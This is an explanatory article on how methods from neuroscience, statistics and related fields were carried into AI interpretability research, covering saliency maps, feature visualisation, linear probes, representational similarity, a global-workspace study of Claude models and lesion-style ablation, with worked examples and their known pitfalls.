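# How neuroscience, compressed sensing, causal inference and statistics shaped AI interpretability research

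## What interpretability studies and what it lacked

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what happens inside trained neural networks. Engineers write the program that trains a network, but training produces the procedure the network uses, in the form of millions or billions of numbers. A person can print out every one of them and still not know why the network labelled a photograph "dog". Researchers had few methods of their own for finding out, so they took many from neuroscience, compressed sensing (a part of signal processing concerned with recovering a signal from few measurements), causal inference and statistics. These fields also have different standards of evidence, which sometimes conflict.

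### How a network turns an input into an output

A neural network does simple arithmetic many times over, in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it, multiplies them by weights, adds up the results and passes on a new list. A weight is a number that training sets and that then stays the same for every input. An activation is a number, or list of numbers, that the network computes internally while processing one particular input. A neuron is one hidden unit of the network, and its activation is a single number, typically of the form

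activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b),

where the x's are activations from the previous layer, the w's are weights and b is a constant that training also sets.

Language models add some further parts to this, which an example can introduce. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model continued with "Austin". The model first splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with a list of numbers. Every layer then adds its results to that list. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. Attention heads and neurons both write to it. An attention head moves information from one token's position to another's.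 The model needs this here because it picks the next word at the position of "is", one place after "Dallas". The neurons work on each position separately. After the last layer, a final set of weights turns the total at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and "Austin" gets the highest score.

That description of the machinery would fit any other prompt equally well, so explaining this answer requires larger units. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, and researchers often take it to be a direction in activation space, meaning a particular pattern across many neurons. A circuit is a subset of components and connections that, according to the researchers who propose it, carries out a behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues proposed a circuit in which features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to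 favour "Austin". To test this, they suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin operating alongside the two-step route, so even this simple example has more than one cause. The example is also a favourable one, because their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

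Individual neurons are easy to identify but hard to interpret, because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Another neuron in the same network detects cars by responding to windows above wheels, but the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues named this superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. A space of *n* dimensions has only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*, which leaves room for many more features than dimensions.

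The drawback is that the basic unit of explanation, the feature, becomes hard to define. Olah and colleagues define it as any single-number function of the input, usually a direction. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, also require that it cannot be split into simpler independent factors, but not that a human could understand it. Lindsey and colleagues call their notion of a feature "fuzzy".

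### Saliency maps and striking examples

In the mid-2010s the networks that attracted most of this attention classified photographs, and a favourite tool was the saliency map, a picture that marks the pixels on which a classification most depends. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, reasoned from the simplest possible classifier, one that multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. There the size of a pixel's weight just is its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any one image I₀ its score S for a class behaves almost as if it were:

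S(I) ≈ w·I + b, with w = ∂S/∂I at I₀.

The derivatives in w are used in place of the weights. Each one measures how fast the score would change if its pixel changed slightly. Backpropagation, which also computes the adjustments to the network's weights during training, yields all the derivatives in one backward pass. For a colour image, Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute derivative among the colour channels at each pixel and plotted the result.

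They tested the maps by using them to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 competition on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which is respectable because their network had learned only from labels and never from the positions of objects. The result is evidence that the maps can locate a dog in a photograph, but it doesn't establish whether they also show the network's grounds for answering "dog". Some kinds of saliency map later looked much the same after researchers had randomised the network's weights. The linear approximation also holds only for images very close to the one being examined.

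The other common practice was to collect and look at the inputs that most strongly activate some part of a network. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, did this for feature maps, which are banks of neurons that apply the same weights at every place in the image. For each map they took the nine strongest responses and projected them back to pixels to show which structures in the image had caused them. In one case the nine image patches seemed to have nothing in common, but the projections showed the grass in the background. Zeiler and Fergus also used the method to find faults in the early layers of an existing network. They corrected these with smaller and more closely spaced filters, which improved classification.

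Zeiler and Fergus also slid a grey square across images and watched the output. When the square hid a Pomeranian's face but left a ball in view, the most probable label became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map responded to the lettering, while the classification depended most on the wheel. The second result is more important because it counts against the practice of collecting strong responses. The intervention showed that the most active part of a network need not be the part that matters for its answer.

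Much of the evidence was still pictorial. According to the survey *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018), a major limitation of visualisation was that the people who had invented a method typically interpreted its results by eye.

### No agreed definition and no agreed test

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016; journal version 2018), Lipton observed that "interpretability" had "no formal technical meaning", although papers kept claiming that their models were interpretable. People said they wanted interpretability for trust, fairness, clues about causes in the world, or confidence that a model would keep working in new conditions. Some offered transparency, an understanding of how the model works. Others offered post-hoc explanations, which give useful information about a prediction but may not show how the model works. Examples include saliency maps and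 sentences that a second model generates to justify the first one's decision.

Lipton cites a case that shows why the difference matters, in which a model for predicting deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk. Asthma patients in the data did die less often, but only because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A doctor who wants to use the model for triage needs to know about that treatment, and even a perfect account of the model's arithmetic would not reveal it. Lipton recommends that anyone who claims interpretability define it, and that anyone who offers a post-hoc explanation state its objective and show that the explanation achieves it. He warns that people might otherwise optimise explanations for plausibility and get misleading ones.

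In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) found "little consensus" on what interpretability is or how to measure it, and thought that existing evaluations mostly relied on the idea that "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed three kinds of test. In an application-grounded test, experts use the explanation in their real work, such as doctors making diagnoses. A human-grounded test gives ordinary people a simplified task, such as predicting a model's output from an input and an explanation. A functionally-grounded test involves no people and scores the explanation by a formal proxy such as sparsity, meaning that the model relies on few features. They recommended this third kind, the cheapest to run, mainly where experiments with people had already validated the proxy.

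These tests were sensible, but an explanation can pass all three and still misdescribe the computation, because they assess only whether it serves a person or resembles explanations that do. For example, if dogs and grass nearly always occur together in the test photographs, someone might predict a classifier's outputs very well from the rule "it looks for dogs" even though the network responds to grass. Doshi-Velez and Kim were aware that an explanation may fail to match a causal structure, but they did not set out a procedure for checking the match inside a network. That check was central to the kind of interpretability that later borrowed from the natural sciences.

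Later papers repeated the complaint. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) focused on improving scientific practice rather than on definitions, arguing that fixing the technical faults of individual methods would not remove the habits that had let those faults through. In the same year, Olah and colleagues wrote that the field still had no consensus on what to study, how to study it or how to evaluate the results. They considered the benchmarks and user studies used as standards in neighbouring fields, but suggested instead that researchers treat a network as a biologist treats an organism and make claims about it that an experiment could refute. Five years later, Lindsey and colleagues still called the field "pre-paradigmatic".

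### Four borrowings and four questions

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes a shift from asking why a model made one particular decision to asking how it solves a whole class of problems. It calls work on the second question "mechanistic" interpretability, though other researchers use the label differently. A heat map over one photograph does little to answer the second question. Methods from the older sciences looked more promising, and they arrived roughly in this order.

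Neuroscience influenced the field from the start. Sharkey and colleagues connect the early studies of single units to the "neuron doctrine", the view that the individual neuron is the structural and functional unit of the nervous system. By 2020 Olah and colleagues were using the techniques of visual neuroscience to establish what a neuron detects. Statistics followed in 2018 and 2019, when researchers began to run their methods on randomised networks and on tasks with random labels, to see how much of a finding remained. In 2020 and 2021 researchers used causal inference, first to trace which internal components carry an effect from input to output, and then to test whether a network as a whole carries out a given algorithm. Compressed sensing came last, in 2022, when researchers used a small artificial model to show when superposition arises. From 2023 researchers trained sparse autoencoders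 on language models to separate the overlapping features. In his short history *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, describes the sparse autoencoder as an existing technique from signal processing that let the work resume after superposition had stalled it.

These dates mark roughly when each borrowing became a regular practice. For example, Zeiler and Fergus were already removing whole layers in 2013 to measure what each contributed, which is close to what a neuroscientist does with a lesion.

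A method that works in one field works there for a reason, and the reason may not travel with it. Four questions therefore apply to each borrowing:

1. What assumption made the method valid at home?
2. How did researchers carry it over to networks, and what did they change on the way?
3. What counts as success?
4. Which failures did the home field already know about, and did they come along?

The saliency map shows what can go wrong even when a method is adapted from something as simple as a linear classifier. In a linear classifier, a pixel's weight gives its importance for every image. The same formula still produces a number for each pixel in a deep network, but the assumption that lets us read that number as importance holds only for one image and others very similar to it.

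### A brain and a network as objects of study

Interpretability took its most general methods from neuroscience, where they were developed to work with limited access to the brain. A neuroscientist can record from only some of the neurons, has limited choice over which, and can present only a limited number of stimuli. The essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* points out that in an artificial network, a researcher can record every neuron's response to as many stimuli as desired, and that recordings over millions of natural stimuli are not unusual. Researchers can also inspect the weights. Olah and colleagues read an algorithm for detecting curves from the weights of InceptionV1, then set the weights of a replacement by hand to implement it, and the replacement behaved much like the original.

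A researcher can also set any activation to any value, rerun the network from the same starting point, and then undo the change completely, which no laboratory could do with a living brain. Elhage and colleagues used this to measure how much a small language model depended on chains of attention heads, in which one head passes information to the next. They ran the model once and saved its attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws from every other. In a second run they imposed those patterns, saved the output of every head, and replaced it with zeros, so that only the direct path from input to output remained. In a third run they inserted the saved outputs, which added the paths through a single head. Further runs added longer paths in the same way. The drop in prediction error with each added set of paths measured what that set contributed. Chains of two heads contributed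 little in this model.

Researchers can also build an untrained copy of a network, with the same architecture but random weights, to see what a measurement gives when the network has learned nothing. Elhage and colleagues tested whether the attention heads of a one-layer model copy words, meaning that they make a word they attend to more likely to come next. They summarised each head by a matrix and looked at its eigenvalues, the factors by which the matrix stretches certain combinations of words. Copying requires positive eigenvalues. With random weights, positive and negative eigenvalues were about equally common, while in the trained model the eigenvalues of 10 of the 12 heads were strongly skewed towards positive values. Readers could not have judged that result without the random comparison. Elhage and colleagues did not take it as proof of copying, because a matrix can have only positive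 eigenvalues and still make some words less likely to follow themselves.

Sharkey and colleagues are right that researchers have a degree of access and control "simply not possible in biological systems", but that access does not provide a summary. Elhage and colleagues could work out exactly how each head of their one-layer model affects its predictions, but the table for a single head had about 2.5 billion entries. They compared this to looking at the weights of a giant linear regression. The algorithm was no longer a mystery, but it was far too large to hold in mind.

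The same access lets researchers test the borrowed tools themselves. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, argued that neuroscientists have little empirical evidence that their common analysis methods quickly identify the phenomena they are looking for, and that artificial networks are a suitable place to find out whether they do. Interpretability researchers were adopting some of those methods because of their record with brains, where nobody could check the results against a known answer.

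## Neuroscience: recording single units and decoding populations

### Tuning curves and their substitutes

A tuning curve is a graph of how strongly one nerve cell responds as an experimenter varies one property of the stimulus. The method became famous around 1960 through the experiments of David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who recorded from single cells in a cat's visual cortex while they showed the animal bars of light at different angles. A typical cell fired fastest at one angle and almost stopped firing as the bar turned away from it. The tuning curve plots the cell's average firing rate r(θ) against the bar's angle θ, and researchers label the cell by the angle at the curve's peak, for example as a "detector of vertical edges".

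The label depends on the assumptions that the experimenter has varied the property the cell responds to and that no untested stimulus excites the cell as much. Both are reasonable for edges in early visual cortex, where an experimenter can test every angle in minutes. They are much harder to defend deeper in the visual system. Nobody knows in advance which property to vary for a cell that responds to faces, so researchers show a collection of pictures and report which ones excite the cell.

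Researchers who study networks usually face that harder case, and they have two substitutes for the curve. One is to run a large dataset through the network and look at the top-activating examples, as Zeiler and Fergus did with patches of photographs. The other, feature visualisation, constructs an input instead of searching for one:

x* = arg maxₓ a(x),

where a(x) is the neuron's activation for the image x. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) traces this formulation to Erhan, Bengio and others. In practice a program starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels in many small steps, guided by derivatives from backpropagation.

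*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) argues that an image optimised to excite a neuron can separate what makes the neuron fire from what merely tends to appear alongside it. But optimisation without constraints produces a kind of noise that excites the neuron strongly and looks like nothing recognisable. Researchers therefore blur the image, jitter it between steps, or force it to resemble natural photographs. With the strongest constraints, it is unclear whether a detail came from the network or from the constraint.

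A single optimised image can also mislead. One appeared to show the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert made the program produce several images that differed from one another, some had no eyes, which suggested that the neuron responded mostly to the texture of fur. The photographs that activated the neuron most strongly were broadly consistent with this, and included a spoon that resembled dog fur in texture and colour.

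### Curve detectors and the claims of "Zoom In"

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues turned this kind of work into a programme with three claims, which they called speculative. The first is that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, and that researchers can study both rigorously. The third, universality, is that analogous features and circuits form in different models trained on different tasks. They modelled the list on Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells from 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong.

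The strongest example in "Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" is a family of neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at its own orientation. The paper gives seven arguments that these neurons detect curves, and describes several of the methods as classics of visual neuroscience. The researchers drew artificial curves of varying orientation and curvature. Each neuron fired only near its expected orientation, and not strongly for straight lines or sharp corners. They also rotated natural images that excited one neuron, and as its activation faded, the neuron for the next orientation began to fire. The acknowledgements thank the neuroscientist Brian Wandell for pressing the researchers in 2019 about "not using tuning curves" and about the importance of families of neurons.

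Other arguments came from the network's weights, including how later neurons use the curve detectors to detect circles and spirals. Few claims about what a biological neuron responds to have this kind of support. But Olah and colleagues did not rule out that a rare second stimulus also excites the neurons, and in 2026 researchers reopened the question of how to interpret the evidence in *Zoom In*.

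There was much less evidence for universality. Olah and colleagues had seen curve detectors in several architectures, but they called this evidence anecdotal. They also explained that existing studies of correlated neurons in different networks could not resolve the question, because neurons that detect different features can still be highly correlated. For example, a detector of fur and a detector of dogs' bodies would be highly correlated over a set of photographs.

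### Concept cells and multimodal neurons

The best-known comparison between single units in brains and in networks involves much more abstract stimuli. In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported recordings from the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, in epilepsy patients who had electrodes there for medical reasons. One cell responded to photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) described similar units in CLIP, a network that OpenAI had trained to match images with text. One responds to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. According to OpenAI, most neurons in the version they studied were "readily interpretable" using top-activating examples and feature visualisation.

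The resemblance is striking, but the neuroscientists themselves pointed out a weakness in the patient recordings. An experimenter has time to show a patient perhaps a hundred pictures, so a cell that responds to one of them almost certainly responds to other things too. One cell that fired for Jennifer Aniston also fired for Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*, researchers now tend to speak of "concept neurons" and regard the older idea of a "grandmother neuron" reserved for one person as outdated.

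Researchers could show CLIP as many pictures as they liked and use what they learned to make it misclassify images. A "finance" neuron responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$", and OpenAI used such text to make the network classify a dog as a piggy bank. This is some evidence that the neuron affects the answer, although the dollar signs could also have acted through other neurons. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) gives more direct evidence from other models, where changing the activations of multimodal neurons removed concepts from image captions.

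A catalogue of individual neurons did not explain everything CLIP could recognise. CLIP could often tell that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, and sometimes in which neighbourhood, but OpenAI's researchers found no San Francisco neuron, nor any neat combination of "California" and "city" neurons. They suspected that the information lay in a direction across many neurons or in some more complex shape.

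### Polysemantic neurons and labels that change

Some neurons did not fit any single label. An early example, from 2017, is the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cats and cars. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert generated several different images to excite it and got cats, foxes and cars. They concluded that neurons may not be the right units for understanding networks. Olah and colleagues rejected the explanation that the neuron detects some subtle shape shared by cats and cars, because the visualisations contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things.

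A neuron like this has no single peak that researchers can use to label it, and it also makes circuits harder to trace. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections that researchers can't consider individually. Olah and colleagues attributed this mixing of meanings to superposition.

If neurons are the wrong units, other directions in activation space may be better, but it was not obvious how to find them. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert cite one study in which random directions seemed just as meaningful as neurons and another in which neurons were interpretable more often. In their own experience, random directions often seemed interpretable, though less often than neurons did. This is a problem for labeling units by their top examples, because if the images that most strongly activate a random direction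 often look coherent, then coherence is weak evidence that the network uses a direction for anything.

Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found the same weakness with a different method. They gave BERT, a language model, a large dataset of sentences, chose a neuron in its final layer and read the sentences that activated it most. The sentences seemed to share a simple theme. When they repeated this with the same neuron and a different dataset, the theme changed. They showed that this happens generally in BERT.

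Their explanation distinguishes a global concept direction, along which a concept grows stronger in every dataset, from a dataset-level direction, along which it grows stronger only within one dataset. Each dataset occupies its own part of activation space, and its most extreme sentences in a given direction will have something in common for reasons that may be specific to that part. For example, the same neuron might pick out angry complaints from reviews and place names from an encyclopaedia. The survey *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023) adds that some meaningful global directions remained in BERT despite the illusion. Some labels are therefore useful, but a label from a single dataset is a hypothesis about that dataset. Neuroscientists with a hundred pictures had the same problem, and more pictures help only if they are also more varied.

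### From brain decoding to linear probes

Neuroscientists also decoded information from many units at once when no single unit carried it. In 2005 Yukiyasu Kamitani and Frank Tong trained linear classifiers on brain scans to tell which of eight orientations a person was looking at. Each point in such a scan pools the activity of many cells and responds at most slightly more to one orientation than to the others, but a weighted sum over many points identified the orientation well.

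The linear probe is the same method applied to a network. A researcher freezes the network, collects activations h for inputs with a known label y (1 if the property is present, 0 if not) and fits

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here p is the estimated probability that the property is present. Training adjusts only the probe's weights w and constant b, to minimise the average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]. High accuracy on new inputs means a weighted sum of the activations predicts the property. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio popularised such probes in 2016 by attaching one to every layer of a network.

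Using a linear classifier is justified in both fields because a downstream neuron roughly computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it could extract whatever information a linear classifier can. This is close to literally true in an artificial network, but it doesn't show that later layers actually use that information.

Suppose a layer has two activations: h₁ is 1 when a photograph contains a dog, and h₂ is 1 when it was taken outdoors. The network's score for "dog" is 3h₁ + 0h₂. A probe with w = (0, 10) and b = −5 gives outdoor photographs a probability of 0.993 and indoor ones 0.007, so it decodes the setting almost perfectly. But changing h₂ would not change the "dog" score. If most of the dogs in the training photographs were outdoors, a probe could also predict "outdoors" fairly well from h₁ alone, even in a network that didn't represent the setting. A flexible enough probe can even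 learn a task that the network never learned, which is why researchers later introduced control tasks.

### Comparing systems by their distances

A researcher has to name a property before training a probe for it. Representational similarity analysis, which Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, Marieke Mur and Peter Bandettini introduced in 2008, does not require a named property, and it can compare a brain with a model even though their units do not correspond. The researcher presents the same stimuli to both systems, calculates the distance between each system's responses to every pair of stimuli, and compares the two tables of distances.

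Suppose a cat, a dog and a car produce the responses (2, 1), (2, 2) and (6, 5) at two recording sites in a brain, and the activations (0, 0, 0), (1, 2, 2) and (4, 4, 7) in three neurons of a network. The ordinary straight-line distances are:

| Pair | Brain | Network |
|---|---|---|
| cat and dog | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| dog and car | 5.0 | 6.2 |
| cat and car | 5.7 | 9.0 |

Both systems put the pairs in the same order, so the rank correlation between the columns is 1, and the ordinary correlation is 0.94. With so few stimuli this is weak evidence, because three distances have only six possible orders and two unrelated systems would agree about one time in six. More stimuli make chance agreement less likely, but the tables could still match when the two systems represent different properties. For example, the brain might place the cat near the dog because both are animals, and the network might do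 so because both are furry.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Simon Kornblith and colleagues proposed in 2019 for comparing networks and layers, works with similarities instead of distances. Let X be a table of one system's activations, with a row for each stimulus and a column for each neuron, after subtracting each column's average. Then K = XXᵀ holds the inner product of every pair of rows, a measure of how alike two stimuli are to that system. With L as the corresponding table for the second system,

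CKA = tr(KL) / √(tr(KK) · tr(LL)).

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two tables, and the denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1. Rotating the axes of activation space or multiplying all activations by a constant does not change the score. The example above scores 0.96.

The car accounts for much of that score. If it lies far enough from both animals in each system, CKA approaches 1 however the systems represent cats and dogs, because the largest differences dominate the sums. For the same reason, CKA can miss a change in a direction with little variance, even if the network's behaviour depends on that direction. CKA is also biased upward when neurons greatly outnumber stimuli. If we fill both tables with independent random numbers, every stimulus is about equally far from every other in both, and CKA is again near 1. A corrected version removes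 most of this bias, but even with the correction, similar geometry is not evidence that two systems compute the same thing.

### The global workspace and the Jacobian lens

In 2026 interpretability researchers at Anthropic borrowed a theory as well as methods. Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, holds that the brain consists of many specialised processors working in parallel and mostly unconsciously. Information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity that all the processors can read. This theory and related work on conscious access describe five properties of accessible information. A person can report it, summon or dismiss it deliberately, reason with it in steps, and use it flexibly for many purposes, while most processing goes on without it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace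 in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) tested whether some representations in Claude models have the same properties, and took no position on whether the models have subjective experience.

They looked first for representations that a model is disposed to put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, begins with the derivatives of the residual stream after the last layer with respect to the residual stream at an earlier layer ℓ. A table of such derivatives is a Jacobian. They averaged it over a thousand prompts, over positions t and over all positions t′ from t onwards:

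J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t.

The lens reads an activation h_ℓ by multiplying it by J_ℓ and applying the model's own final step, which gives a ranked list of words. Saliency maps use the same linear approximation for one image at a time, whereas the lens averages it over many contexts to try to isolate what an activation generally makes the model more likely to say. Each word in the vocabulary has its own direction, and Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the activations that can be formed by combining a few of these directions.

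The way the lens works guaranteed some connection with verbal report. A more informative experiment split the model's representation of a concept into a part inside the J-space, which held only 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping the J-space part for another concept's brought the new concept into the top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the remainder was swapped.

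The tests of deliberate control and reasoning were less closely tied to the lens's definition. When researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence, "nine" and then "seven" appeared in the lens at successive layers. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model had "spider" in its J-space, and swapping that for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Such swaps succeeded on 70% of 50 two-step questions. The evidence for flexible use was weaker. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about capital, language and continent to match, but across a range of concepts and questions only 76 of 192 swaps worked, rising to 101 at double strength.

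The test of selectivity gives an example of information that can be read from a model but that the model apparently doesn't use. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task. Swapping it for "French" made the model name French as the language and Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish. The swap covered only the words of the question, so the model may have relied on the unchanged passage.

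An experiment on ordinary probes had a similar result. The researchers built probe directions for the unspoken middle step of 90 two-step questions and split each direction into a part in the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part held roughly 10–15% of the variance but changed the answer in 61% of trials. The remainder changed it in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers prevented it from acting through the J-space. Most of what such a probe picks up therefore had little direct effect on the answer, and a variance-weighted measure such as CKA could easily overlook the J-space part. Gurnee and colleagues used CKA only to compare the lens directions of different layers, and found early, middle and late blocks. Further measurements suggested that the J-space functions as a workspace only in the middle block.

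The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuronal version of the theory, discussed the work with the Anthropic team while it was under way. In their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they call the finding a landmark but list what was missing. Their theory predicts "ignition", a sudden all-or-nothing entry into the workspace. In an analysis added after their first draft, the Anthropic team blended the input representations of two country names in varying proportions. In early layers, the activations followed the blend smoothly. From about 38% of the way through the model, they jumped to one country or the other. This measurement didn't depend on the lens. The jump fits ignition, but a network that must settle on one of two interpretations could show a sharp switch without having a workspace.

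The brain's workspace depends on loops that sustain activity, whereas a language model passes information through its layers in one direction and can loop only by reading its own output. Dehaene and Naccache estimate that human working memory holds three or four items. The J-space holds about 25 active word directions, although many of these represent aspects of the same idea, and when the model read a list of unrelated words, the J-space held only about six of them at a time. The original theory also predicted dedicated workspace neurons, but the J-space consists of directions spread across ordinary neurons. Dehaene and Naccache now want to know whether recordings from prefrontal cortex will reveal a similar overlapping code.

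Gurnee and colleagues borrowed the functions the theory describes but much less of its anatomy, and their evidence is strongest for verbal report and multi-step reasoning. They could not tell whether the first third of the model lacks workspace content or the lens fails to read it. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions contribute very noisy derivatives, which corrupt the average. Their improved J++ lens groups similar activations, calculates a Jacobian for each group and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. In their preliminary tests, it recovered the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, so the original lens had missed at least some content that was present in the model.

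## Neuroscience: lesions and stimulation

### What damage can show

Recording and decoding can show that a brain or a network contains some information, but not whether its behaviour depends on that information. Neuroscientists have long studied brain damage to find out. In 1861 the surgeon Paul Broca examined the brain of a patient who had understood speech but could say little except "tan", and found damage in the left frontal lobe. He concluded that this region was necessary for speaking.

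Knowing that a region is necessary for a task reveals little about what the region does, since cutting a radio's power cable also stops the music. A dissociation, in which damage impairs one task and spares another, is more informative. The patient's damage, for example, impaired speech but spared understanding. But speaking might be the harder task, which almost any damage would affect first. In 1874 Carl Wernicke described patients with the opposite pattern, who spoke fluently but understood little. Two opposite patterns like these form a double dissociation. Difficulty alone can't explain both, so neurologists inferred that speaking and understanding rely on at least partly separate mechanisms.

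The inference assumes that a lesion removes one part without changing how the rest works, and that the tasks rely on different operations.

### Lesions in a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a chip that engineers already understood completely, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed the wiring of its 3,510 transistors accurately enough to run video games in simulation. The chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and switches on the parts that carry it out. These parts, such as an adder, are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording tested whether the methods would recover anything like this description.

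Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play them, so the data covered only the games starting up. The researchers lesioned each transistor in turn by forcing its input high, which left it permanently on, and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game. Of these lesions, 1,560 stopped all three games, 200 stopped two and 186 stopped only one. The rest had no effect.

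A lesion that stops only Donkey Kong shows that the game needs the damaged transistor, but it doesn't show that the transistor is specific to that game. By the usual reasoning, this is a Donkey Kong transistor, and a second lesion that stops only Space Invaders completes a double dissociation. Jonas and Kording call such a finding "grossly misleading" because the transistors carry out simple functions, such as parts of an adder, that any program can use. Every game uses many of the chip's functions at once. A lesion may stop only one game because that game needs a function before its first frame, while another needs it only later.

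The other methods gave results that looked much like published findings about brains. Some transistors switched at rates strongly tuned to the brightness of the latest pixel, although the five that Jonas and Kording displayed had no direct role in setting that brightness. Average activity in regions of the chip showed brain-like rhythms, which were by-products of the computation. An analysis of the wiring found several types of transistor in a chip that has only one physical type. A statistical test for influence between regions correctly found that the registers, which hold numbers, affect the accumulator, which collects results. For Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

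Jonas and Kording had complete data, so more data would not have helped. They suggest that they would have learned more from lesions if they could have made the chip repeat a single arithmetic operation, and that they could have searched for an adder if a theory had predicted one. They also acknowledge that a mammal's brain is far more specialised than this chip, which makes the chip an unusually hard case for methods that try to match parts to behaviours.

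Language models may be hard cases too. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition and school science questions, from five models. They ablated each circuit and, as a control, a random set of outside components matched in size and type. For most tasks, ablating the circuit did more damage than ablating the random set. But when the circuits consisted of attention heads and whole layers of neurons, ablating a different task's circuit did nearly as much damage as ablating the task's own, so the comparison with random components was not enough to show that a circuit was the model's mechanism for its task. The average difference was 0.7 percentage points of accuracy with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another. The circuits for different tasks shared most of their components, much as the three games shared an adder.

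Circuits of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks than circuits of larger components, but they varied from one example to the next. Neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit, compared with 89% for the larger components. Neither kind of circuit was both specific to a task and consistent across its examples.

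### What replaces the missing signal

A surgeon can remove brain tissue, but the later layers of a network still need a number from every component. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that no number represents "nothing here", so a researcher has to choose a replacement value. The basic procedure is to run the network on an input x and record its output, run it again with the component's activation overwritten by that value, and compare the two outputs.

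The choices differ in how much they remove. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits an activation into an average and a deviation that depends on the input:

a(x) = μ + δ(x).

Suppose a component averages 10 over many inputs, gives 12 on the input under study and gives 9 on some other input x′.

| Method | Value inserted | What happens to the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | Both μ and δ(x) disappear |
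| Mean ablation | 10 | μ stays and δ(x) disappears |
| Resample ablation | 9 | μ stays and δ(x′) replaces δ(x) |

Zero ablation is the simplest method, but it can exaggerate a component's importance. If later layers have always received values near 10, a zero may disrupt them even when the component carries almost no information about the input. Mean and resample ablation usually keep the network closer to its normal range, but according to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), they delete only information that varies across the chosen inputs. For example, if every reference prompt is in English, a component that signals to later layers that the text is English will look unnecessary. The mean can also be a value the component never outputs, such as 10 when it outputs 0 on half the inputs and 20 on the rest. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) also uses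 a constant, but searches for the one that harms performance least, so less of the remaining damage comes from a badly chosen value.

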